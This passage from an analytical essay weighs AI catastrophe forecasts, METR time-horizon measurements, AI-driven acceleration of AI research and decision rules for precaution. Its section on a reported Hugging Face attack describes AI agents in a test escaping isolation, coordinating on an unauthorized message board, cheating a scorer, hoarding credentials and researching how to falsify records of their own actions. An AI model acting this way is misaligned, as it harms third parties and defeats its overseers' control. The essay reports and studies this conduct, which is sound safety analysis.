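So the Delphi panel is poor evidence that catastrophe specialists neglect everyday harms. The UCL survey does not support its team's advice that policymakers should work on existing social risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks", because people's main worries can miss serious future risks. In 1970, for example, few people would have named the ozone layer as their main worry about refrigerators.

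### The institute's own plans

ITAS announced that its project on uncontrollable AI would include a Delphi survey after the literature review, followed by interviews with experts about what the results meant for Germany. It also planned to commission outside opinions on specific questions.

The call for one such opinion, ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, offered up to €70,000 for a report due on 30 September 2025. It told applicants to focus on the conditions a catastrophe would require, and how far these already exist, instead of on the speculative scenarios themselves. They were to identify which capabilities the literature considers dangerous, which of these current systems have, and how to test for them, including when several might combine. They also had to determine whether instrumental convergence is an assumption or follows from how advanced AI works, and whether any evidence supports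 it. The call also asked for proposed technical countermeasures and an assessment of whether these could work.

These are questions about machines, and hermeneutics cannot answer them. The call also required authors to separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture, much as Grunwald does when he analyses a future. The institute therefore went beyond interpretation and tried to supply the feasibility check that Karafyllis had found missing from vision assessment.

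In July 2026, the project's publication list contained the literature review and several talks, but no results from the Delphi survey, the interviews or the commissioned opinions. The call left publication of the report to its authors, so it may have appeared elsewhere. A reader relying on the list has the institute's judgement that catastrophe is a "wishful worry", but not the technical assessment that could confirm or correct it.

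### Are expert numbers visions too?

Bareis and colleagues' objection that percentages look more objective than they are also applies to expert surveys. An expert who says 20% must rely partly on guesses, values and stories she has heard, so her number is a present future, as Kurzweil's dates are. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that surveys asking for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that are normal in science. They wanted to know what researchers think now, and Karanam says the answers are valuable for this rather than as predictions. Reading the answers this way is close to Grunwald's mode 3.

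The way people use the numbers supports the objection. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. People now often cite this figure as "p(doom)", usually without the survey question. They have begun to treat the Delphi results similarly. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and 10% as a convenient level for comparison. In their discussion, however, they say that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. MIT's headline says that 18 of the risks "carry" such a probability, and only the sentence below it attributes this to expert judgment.

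Unlike most visions, probability forecasts can be compared for accuracy once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities will score about 0.05 if no such catastrophe occurs by September 2030, and 0.62 if one does. A sceptic who said 2% would score almost 0 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a fair comparison needs many forecasts.

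People can also compare forecasts before the deadline. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. An earlier forecasting tournament produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030. The large gap between these estimates and the Delphi study's may partly reflect different definitions, since the tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million. Both groups would have to answer the same question to show how much they actually disagree.

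The Delphi study's forecasts will be difficult to score. The higher probabilities apply only if nobody adds safeguards, so if governments add some, those forecasts can't be tested. "Pragmatic" efforts are so loosely defined that people will argue about whether they took place. Deaths will be fairly easy to count, but it will be harder to agree on whether AI caused them or whether democratic norms have collapsed worldwide. Forecasters who want a useful record have to write narrower questions, as did most of the forecasters whose predictions researchers have since checked against events.

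The panel's written reasons will remain useful even where its numbers cannot be scored. On AI that pursues its own goals, some experts wrote that current systems have no goals, so any harm would come from human values built into the model. Others thought that researchers had already provided good demonstrations of deception and that developers were not using adequate controls. An interpreter can find assumptions in these comments that are not visible in the average, and a computer scientist can test some of them before 2030.

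## Forecast records, capability measurements and incidents

People can now check some predictions about AI against events, because the predicted dates have passed. This matters for Grunwald's mode 3, which treats visions as documents of the present because nobody has good reasons for ranking them. If some forecasts turn out nearly right and others badly wrong, readers have a reason to take some visions more seriously than others.

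*2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of such forecasts. It rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, although the uneven abilities of AI systems make the claim hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. His forecast was also wrong, and it is easier to judge because he had defined AGI as a program that proves theorems as competently as he does.

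### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025, is much more detailed. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2027 these systems take over all its coding, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people slow down in time and keep control.

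Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, presented the scenario as "highly uncertain". In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. But every added detail makes a story less likely. If a scenario has twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. One can ask how fast events are moving along the path *AI 2027* describes, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true as a whole.

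Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. It also lists some misses, such as his prediction that the United States would limit chip exports to China in 2024, when it did so in 2022. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. These are some of the results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

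| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters graded themselves, but they chose the lower average and published their spreadsheet.

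At 65% of the speed, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32. The step from automated coding to superintelligence would then start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

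Predictions that were less numerical needed more judgement. The scenario said that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the group could not decide whether this counts because users had provoked some of it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". Nobody can score a prediction that a model shares its makers' goals the way they score a benchmark result.

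### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely used measure of AI's progress towards such a future is the time horizon, from the research organization METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

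p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and β says how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

METR put the time horizon of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) at about three and a half minutes, that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at about three and a half hours, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about twelve hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which makes about eight doublings in three years. But METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR first put GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes, and the figure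 rose by more than half when it used a larger set.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do any office worker's daily job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. METR's human testers also know as little about the background as a new employee would.

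Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's curve less impressive and the later part more impressive.

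Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on some work that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

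The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal company data to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests. At 80% reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. This is strong evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It isn't decisive about the trend, since four months is a short period and employees choose which tasks to give to an AI. Naam also says Anthropic has not released comparable data.

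On one version of its timelines model, the pace of *AI 2027* requires an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. This is a measurable prediction, but a test that becomes unreliable above 16 hours cannot check it, and models became too capable for the test before the date arrived.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the development of better AI. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. At the time, this was good evidence that change was slower than some forecasters feared. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher value as plausible.

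METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Alongside this review, METR published a broader finding based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with much uncertainty.

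Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

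Outsiders also cannot check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes checking harder, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

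Given this finding, one of the central numbers in *AI 2027* looks roughly right for one company, less than a year after the scenario's authors graded it as behind schedule. In the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of research on AI software by 1.9 at the end of 2026. But that number compares research with and without AI, whereas METR compares two periods, and Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier one. METR also does not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. These are reasons for caution about the conclusion in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself.)

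Human researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant. There is good evidence that AI speeds up its own development, but not that the process runs without people.

### Forecasts of a slower future

Many experts expect AGI much later than *AI 2027* predicts. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years later, although the two questions are close in meaning. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

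Nobody can check these dates for decades. But forecasts that change this much with the wording of the question and the year it was asked are poor evidence of whether AGI is near or far away.

Some sceptics have made predictions that can be checked sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's expectation of very powerful AI by that date into a more precise claim and gives that claim about a 6% chance. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Making this prediction publicly deserves credit, but its wording is too loose to grade, because people could already argue about whether METR's finding counts as meaningful self-improvement. Forecasters can also underestimate speed. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of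 Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit known software flaws. It had loosened some of the models' usual safeguards. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks, from one another and from the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

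OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

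The agents' written reasoning indicates that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They had already found a general method of producing the right answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

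The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could redact their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had developed in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough answer would require investigators to rerun the models, search the training data and test what happens when parts of the data are missing. Investigators could therefore learn much more about the incident if OpenAI allowed this work.

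OpenAI delayed its largest training runs and paused some others for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent got around network restrictions during training, it announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses slowed the company in a competitive market, so they are better evidence than its statements that it took the danger seriously.

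### Loss of control or faulty containment

Commentators disagreed from the start about what the incident meant. On 22 July, Willison (2026) combined two readings in the title *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. "Accidental" suggests carelessness, while "science fiction" suggests machines that escape.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* collects several expert opinions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI had asked, although it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was right if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means malicious goals. Stephen Casper of Harvard pointed to weak isolation and monitoring.

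Later findings settled part of this dispute by making it hard to maintain that the agents simply did as they were told. Woodward's judgment was based on early reports, which described one agent trying to steal answers. The investigators found hundreds of cooperating agents, most of which did not need the answers. They also found written reasoning in which agents described the attack as outside their task, yet those agents joined it anyway.

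The incident can correctly be described as either loss of control or faulty containment. If a dog escapes through a broken fence and bites someone, the fence was bad and the dog is dangerous. The choice between the descriptions matters because each suggests a remedy and someone to blame. People who see faulty containment will want better isolation and will hold OpenAI responsible for not having it, while people who see loss of control will want different training methods or slower development. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

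OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and added that other companies' models would soon be as capable. Grunwald would call this assigning meaning to an event, and would ask who benefits from it. A warning to the world draws attention to what AI in general can do and away from OpenAI's monitoring, although OpenAI also admitted that its staff had seen unauthorized messages in May without recognizing their importance. The claim about other companies' models is also a prediction that people can check.

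### A critique that relied on facts

Half a year before the attack, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) used evidence to challenge *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi argued that an AI takeover requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct, and that nobody had observed any of them. Unlike the Karlsruhe reviewers, who mainly criticized how people argue about catastrophe, he made claims that later events could contradict.

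Some of his claims still stand. No AI system is known to improve itself over many rounds without people. According to McCandlish's summary of its report, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that resists every correction, and the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. El Louadi's concern about a few companies controlling most computing power also stands, because it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

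His claim that there was no sign of acceleration has not held up. His data end in the third quarter of 2025, and METR's faster period starts in October. He did write that his data could not rule out future acceleration.

His evidence was also weaker than it looked. He calculated the smooth line in his main chart from the growth of computing power and a fixed formula for how models improve with more of it, not from observed test results, so it could hardly have shown AI speeding up research. He also inferred diminishing returns from shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But scores on that test were approaching 100%, so smaller gains didn't necessarily mean slower progress. Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find is a better reason to expect a slowdown.

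The incident is evidence against El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness if he meant planning around human controls, because the agents divided up the work and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. It is not evidence against the claim if he meant something that requires consciousness. He also argued that chatbots' flattery of their users is the opposite of the power-seeking that theories of instrumental convergence predict. But according to OpenAI, some of the agents collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later, which is a small example of such power-seeking.

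The sixty years without an intelligence explosion that he cites are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of that time no machine could do any AI research. He also lists 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observed harms, but this figure is a forecast too.

### What can be tested

Researchers can now test the near-term parts of these visions by measuring how long a task AI can complete, how much faster a company improves its models, and how agents behave when they cannot solve a problem honestly. Grunwald's reason for using mode 3 therefore no longer applies to these parts, although researchers must keep updating the tests as models become too capable for them.

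Only a few people can look for the answers to some other questions. Anthropic has evidence on what might slow its research down, and OpenAI has the model behind the attack and its training data. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and outsiders can't examine most of its reasons. A parliament could change this by requiring companies to give independent investigators access.

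Nobody can yet test directly whether a superintelligent system would permanently escape human control, because no such system exists. Experiments and incidents with weaker models provide some evidence, but people have to judge how far it applies to a superintelligent one, and an AI that behaves well in every test might behave differently once it was strong enough to resist correction. Measurements also can't settle whether a world in which machines do most of the work would be a good one to live in.

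## What interpretation leaves out if a vision may come true

Parliaments have to decide how to treat predictions that no test has yet confirmed or ruled out, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. An interpreter can tell them a lot about such a prediction without telling them how likely it is. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) limits the method to today's images of the future. That limit is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when someone uses an interpretation to decide whether to act on a warning.

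### What alarm tells us about danger

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assessor has a list of 1,000 predicted catastrophes, of which 50, or 5%, are real dangers. The people making the predictions use apocalyptic language and demand immediate action in 45 of the 50 real cases (90%) and 760 of the 950 false ones (80%). A prediction made in this language therefore has a 5.6% chance of being true (45 out of 805), hardly more than the 5% for the list as a whole.

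She could instead test whether the technology can already do something the catastrophe requires, for example whether an AI system can copy itself to outside computers. Suppose she expects a positive result in 60% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones. Then 30 real cases and 95 false ones would test positive, so a positive result raises the chance to 30 in 125, or 24%. A negative result lowers it to 20 in 875, or 2.3%.

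Both calculations use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability:

P(D|E) = P(E|D) × P(D) / [P(E|D) × P(D) + P(E|not D) × P(not D)],

where D means that the danger is real and E is the evidence. What matters is how much more often we see the evidence when the danger is real than when it isn't. For the alarmed language the ratio is 90 to 80, and for the test it is 60 to 10. An interpreter can describe the metaphors of a warning and its religious ancestors in great detail, but she learns nothing about the danger unless these features are more common in true warnings than in false ones, or the other way round.

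The same reasoning limits what debunkers can conclude from an apocalyptic tone, because in this example true warnings sound apocalyptic about as often as false ones. With these numbers, the assessor would learn more from the absence of alarm than from its presence, since the chance that a prediction is true falls to 5 in 195, or 2.6%, if it worries nobody.

Nobody knows the real rates, but historians could estimate them by collecting old warnings, true and false, and comparing how people expressed them. Perhaps people whose warnings came true were more likely to name a mechanism or say what would change their minds. If so, interpretation would provide evidence about danger, but showing this would require many cases with known outcomes, which a study of one author can't supply.

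Grunwald's best reply is that hermeneutic TA extends consequentialist TA, so the interpreter can leave the sorting to her colleagues and even help them with it. Grunwald and Frigo record his view that TA results are chains of if/then statements and that assessors should disclose the "if" parts. An interpreter who finds an unstated "if" in a vision, such as the assumption that nobody will notice an AI system copying itself, gives an engineer something to test. This is a good reply when someone runs the test, but it works less well for the Karlsruhe reviewers, who judged catastrophe implausible without a test.

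### Motives and testimony

Critics of AI risk warnings often ask who gains from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, discusses this question and cites Timnit Gebru's view that the warnings are a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI. If Gebru is right about all of these people, they have a reason to warn us whether or not the danger exists. Their warnings would then be very weak evidence, and the assessor would return to her estimate of about 5%, but the motive gives her no reason to go lower. Similarly, someone who sells burglar alarms has a reason to say that burglaries are increasing, so we would check police records to find out whether they are.

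People's motives matter much more when we have to take their word for something. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. This hardly affects the paper's credibility, because readers can check the premises it sets out for each argument. If the seven authors had instead reported private conversations with frightened engineers, readers would have good reason to ask about the institute's interests. Much of the best evidence about AI currently reaches the public as testimony from the companies and the few outsiders they have given access.

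Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the motive is as widespread as critics think. They point out that the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction included academics, philanthropists and members of civil society, who don't share the executives' possible interest. They add that executives have typically played down risks, as in the tobacco and energy industries.

If that is the usual pattern, a company's warning about its own product is unusual and should count for more. Suppose companies issue warnings that go against their own interest in 30% of the cases where a danger is real and in 10% of those where it isn't. Such a warning would raise the assessor's probability from 5% to almost 14%. But someone first has to establish that the warning does go against the company's interest. A company that warns of dangerous AI may be helping itself if it also asks for rules that only rich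 companies can afford to follow. An interpreter can investigate this, and in this case her work does affect the probability.

Relying on the most respected experts doesn't solve the problem. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, but they disagree completely about whether it could destroy humanity. As Swoboda and colleagues put it, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

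### The cost of missing a true warning

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its sharp, glass-like particles. Britain began to regulate the dust in the 1930s and banned the last kinds of asbestos in 1999. A historian can correctly read her report as a document about Victorian industry and women entering public service. But a minister who read it only in this way would have left workers breathing dust that permanently damaged their lungs.

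Acting on a false warning can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

Grunwald firmly supports precaution. He told Frigo that "trial and error" and "wait and see" are no longer responsible ways to introduce powerful technologies, and he mentions irreversible damage such as the loss of species. But he gives no rule for how likely a danger must be before people should act to prevent it. He also says it is still an open question how to justify the values needed to apply the precautionary principle.

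Meteorologists use a simple rule of this kind, which they call the cost-loss model. Let p be the probability of the danger, C the cost of a precaution, and L the loss that the precaution would avoid. Without the precaution, people can expect to lose p × L on average. With it, they pay C for certain. It is therefore worth paying when

p > C / L.

If heating her orchard for a night costs a fruit grower €1,000, and frost would destroy €20,000 worth of blossom, she should light the heaters when the chance of frost is above 5%, even if she doesn't expect frost.

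Under this rule, evidence changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. Suppose a safeguard against some AI danger costs €10 billion and would avoid a loss of €100 billion, so the threshold is 10%. At a probability of 5%, the government shouldn't buy it. Alarmed rhetoric raises the probability to 5.6%, which is still too low, but a positive test raises it to 24%, which is enough to justify buying. If another safeguard works equally well and costs only €2 billion, the threshold is 2%. The government should then buy it without waiting for the test, because it would be worth having even after a negative result. So even if the Karlsruhe reviewers are right that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, it doesn't follow that policymakers can ignore it.

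Governments can often wait for more evidence as well. Suppose the government in the example runs the test first and buys the €10 billion safeguard only if the result is positive. It then has a 12.5% chance of buying the safeguard, an expected cost of €1.25 billion, and a 2% chance of missing a real danger, an expected loss of €2 billion. The total of €3.25 billion is less than the €5 billion it can expect to lose by never acting, or the €10 billion it would spend by acting at once. It should therefore wait, and pay up to €1.75 billion for the test.

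This calculation assumes that the harm can't occur before the results are known, and that the safeguard will still work then. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. In that case, waiting for conclusive proof would be a bad strategy, however useful the proof might be.

The rule works badly for enormous losses. If someone values the survival of humanity at a trillion trillion euros, the rule justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. It can justify both banning advanced AI because it might kill everyone and hurrying its development because it might prevent a deadly pandemic. The result depends almost entirely on the value someone chooses for L.

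### What a reading can change

Interpreters can seldom estimate p, but they can contribute a lot to such a decision by finding out what people count as a loss. Swoboda and colleagues understand existential risk mainly as human extinction, but they note that the philosopher Toby Ord also includes permanent collapse and dystopias from which humanity can't recover. In one possible future, machines make all the important decisions and people live long, comfortable lives. Some members of a parliament would see this as a catastrophe and others as a success. If an interpreter shows them that they are arguing about what is worth having, they can stop treating their dispute as one about the odds.

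They can also ask who a policy harms. A year's delay in AI development might cost shareholders money, give translators another year of work and make some patients wait longer for a treatment. C combines all these effects into a single figure, so two policies with the same C can differ greatly in fairness, and the people they harm may have had no say in either.

Above all, interpreters can add options. Grunwald complains of a widespread belief that there is no alternative, and told Frigo that TA can be subversive simply by presenting one. A cheaper option lowers the threshold for action, as the €2 billion safeguard did. A vision can also exclude options without anyone rejecting them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) judges that a vision of plants that no longer need people to keep them safe is almost certainly driving the introduction of AI in nuclear power. A regulator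 who accepts this vision will compare one automated system with another and may never ask whether to keep the human operators. The proposed observatory would question such visions as part of preparing for AI in the sector, so its staff would not have to choose between interpretation and foresight.

### False precision and other dangers of taking visions literally

Grunwald's supporters could object that the decision rule makes guesses look like knowledge. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a good example. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, divides the path to it into ten necessary steps, gives each a probability between 16% and 95%, and multiplies them to get 0.4%.

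Such a product is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Ten steps at 58% each also give about 0.4%, while ten steps at 70% each give almost 3%. Few people can tell a 58% chance from a 70% chance by judgement alone, but a government with a threshold of 2% would act only in the second case. The method can also push the result down, because it is easier to list obstacles than to foresee how people might get around them.

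The objection is a reason to be careful with such figures, but people still have to estimate. A government that does nothing is still assuming that p is below C / L, even if no one has written down a number. A rough range is often enough, since someone who can't decide between 3% and 15% can still say that the chance is above 2%.

Attention is also scarce, and a parliament that investigated every alarming vision would have no time for anything else. Anyone weighing a precaution should therefore count the hearings and researchers it takes away from other subjects. Swoboda and colleagues largely reject the charge of distraction, but they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and offensive material from training data may help with present harms, but on some accounts it would do nothing against an existential risk. Such trade-offs are a good reason to begin with informative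 tests and safeguards that need few resources, but they don't justify dismissing a subject before anyone has looked at the evidence.

People who take a vision literally may also see fewer choices than they have. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and mostly argued about how quickly the United States should catch up. An interpreter could have pointed out that the air force and the Democratic opposition both gained from talk of a "missile gap", and asked what else the country might do. Today, a government convinced that its rival will build superintelligence may likewise consider only ways to build it first.

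This is the best argument for interpreting a vision before acting on it. But the missile gap also shows that interpretation can't establish whether a claim is true. The air force would have had the same interest in the story whether the Soviet Union had a handful of such missiles or hundreds. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961 by showing that it had only a handful.

### When a question should leave mode 3

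In Grunwald's scheme, a subject should move from interpretation (mode 3) to comparing scenarios (mode 2) once people agree on a range of plausible futures, and someone has to decide when they have agreed.

In the interview with Frigo, Grunwald says that interpretation suits the earliest stage of a technology, that assessors can write scenarios once its products and uses become visible, and that they can help engineers once specific designs are under discussion. But he doesn't say how much knowledge is enough to move from one approach to the next, who decides, or how often to check again.

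His sequence is also risky if the danger arrives with the product. Assessors could wait to test nanoparticles until they were on the market, but if an AI system became able to resist all human correction, people might discover this only when they tried to correct it.

Agreement about the range of plausible futures is also a poor signal, because either side can refuse to agree. A better rule could use the ratio from the first example, with assessors moving a claim out of mode 3 as soon as someone has a test whose result is clearly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The parties would then have to agree on the test, but they could still disagree about the vision.

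Under this rule, assessors would treat claims within the same vision differently. They could already move the claim that AI speeds up AI research out of interpretation, but not the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. They could also return a claim to interpretation if its test stopped working. The rule fits Grunwald's principle that the choice of method should depend on the available knowledge, though he did not propose the rule himself.

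### Early-warning signs

Such a rule is useful only if people look for evidence before they urgently need it. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose what to look for. They named their warning signs after the canaries that miners took underground to detect bad air. Experts suggest milestones that might precede a major change in AI, then together draw a diagram with arrows showing how one milestone leads to another. If many later developments depend on a milestone, it is a good candidate for a canary, because reaching it would bring all of them closer.

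*Artificial Canaries* illustrates the method with two subjects, the harmful effects of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Its purpose is close to Grunwald's. Cremer and Whittlestone hope that early warnings will give the public time to influence a technology through participatory technology assessment, instead of leaving governments to react afterwards.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes an article that offered three "canaries" as a guide to when people should start paying attention to the risks of AGI: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and systems that can hold a conversation and answer complex queries. Chatbots have clearly reached the last of these. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but people can still argue about whether driving is "fully" autonomous if it works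 only in certain places. A government could have watched closely for all three and still not known what to do when one was reached.

More recent candidates have similar problems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers named milestones that would change their minds about whether AI will take over AI research. Coding ability came up most often, in eight of the 22 interviews that discussed milestones. One participant would be impressed by 10,000 lines of error-free code. Another would look for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive.

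Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they have already passed that mark, but METR found a much smaller acceleration in the company's progress. The two figures measure different things, so a government that had chosen "ten times as productive" as its canary would now have to argue about whether that threshold had been reached.

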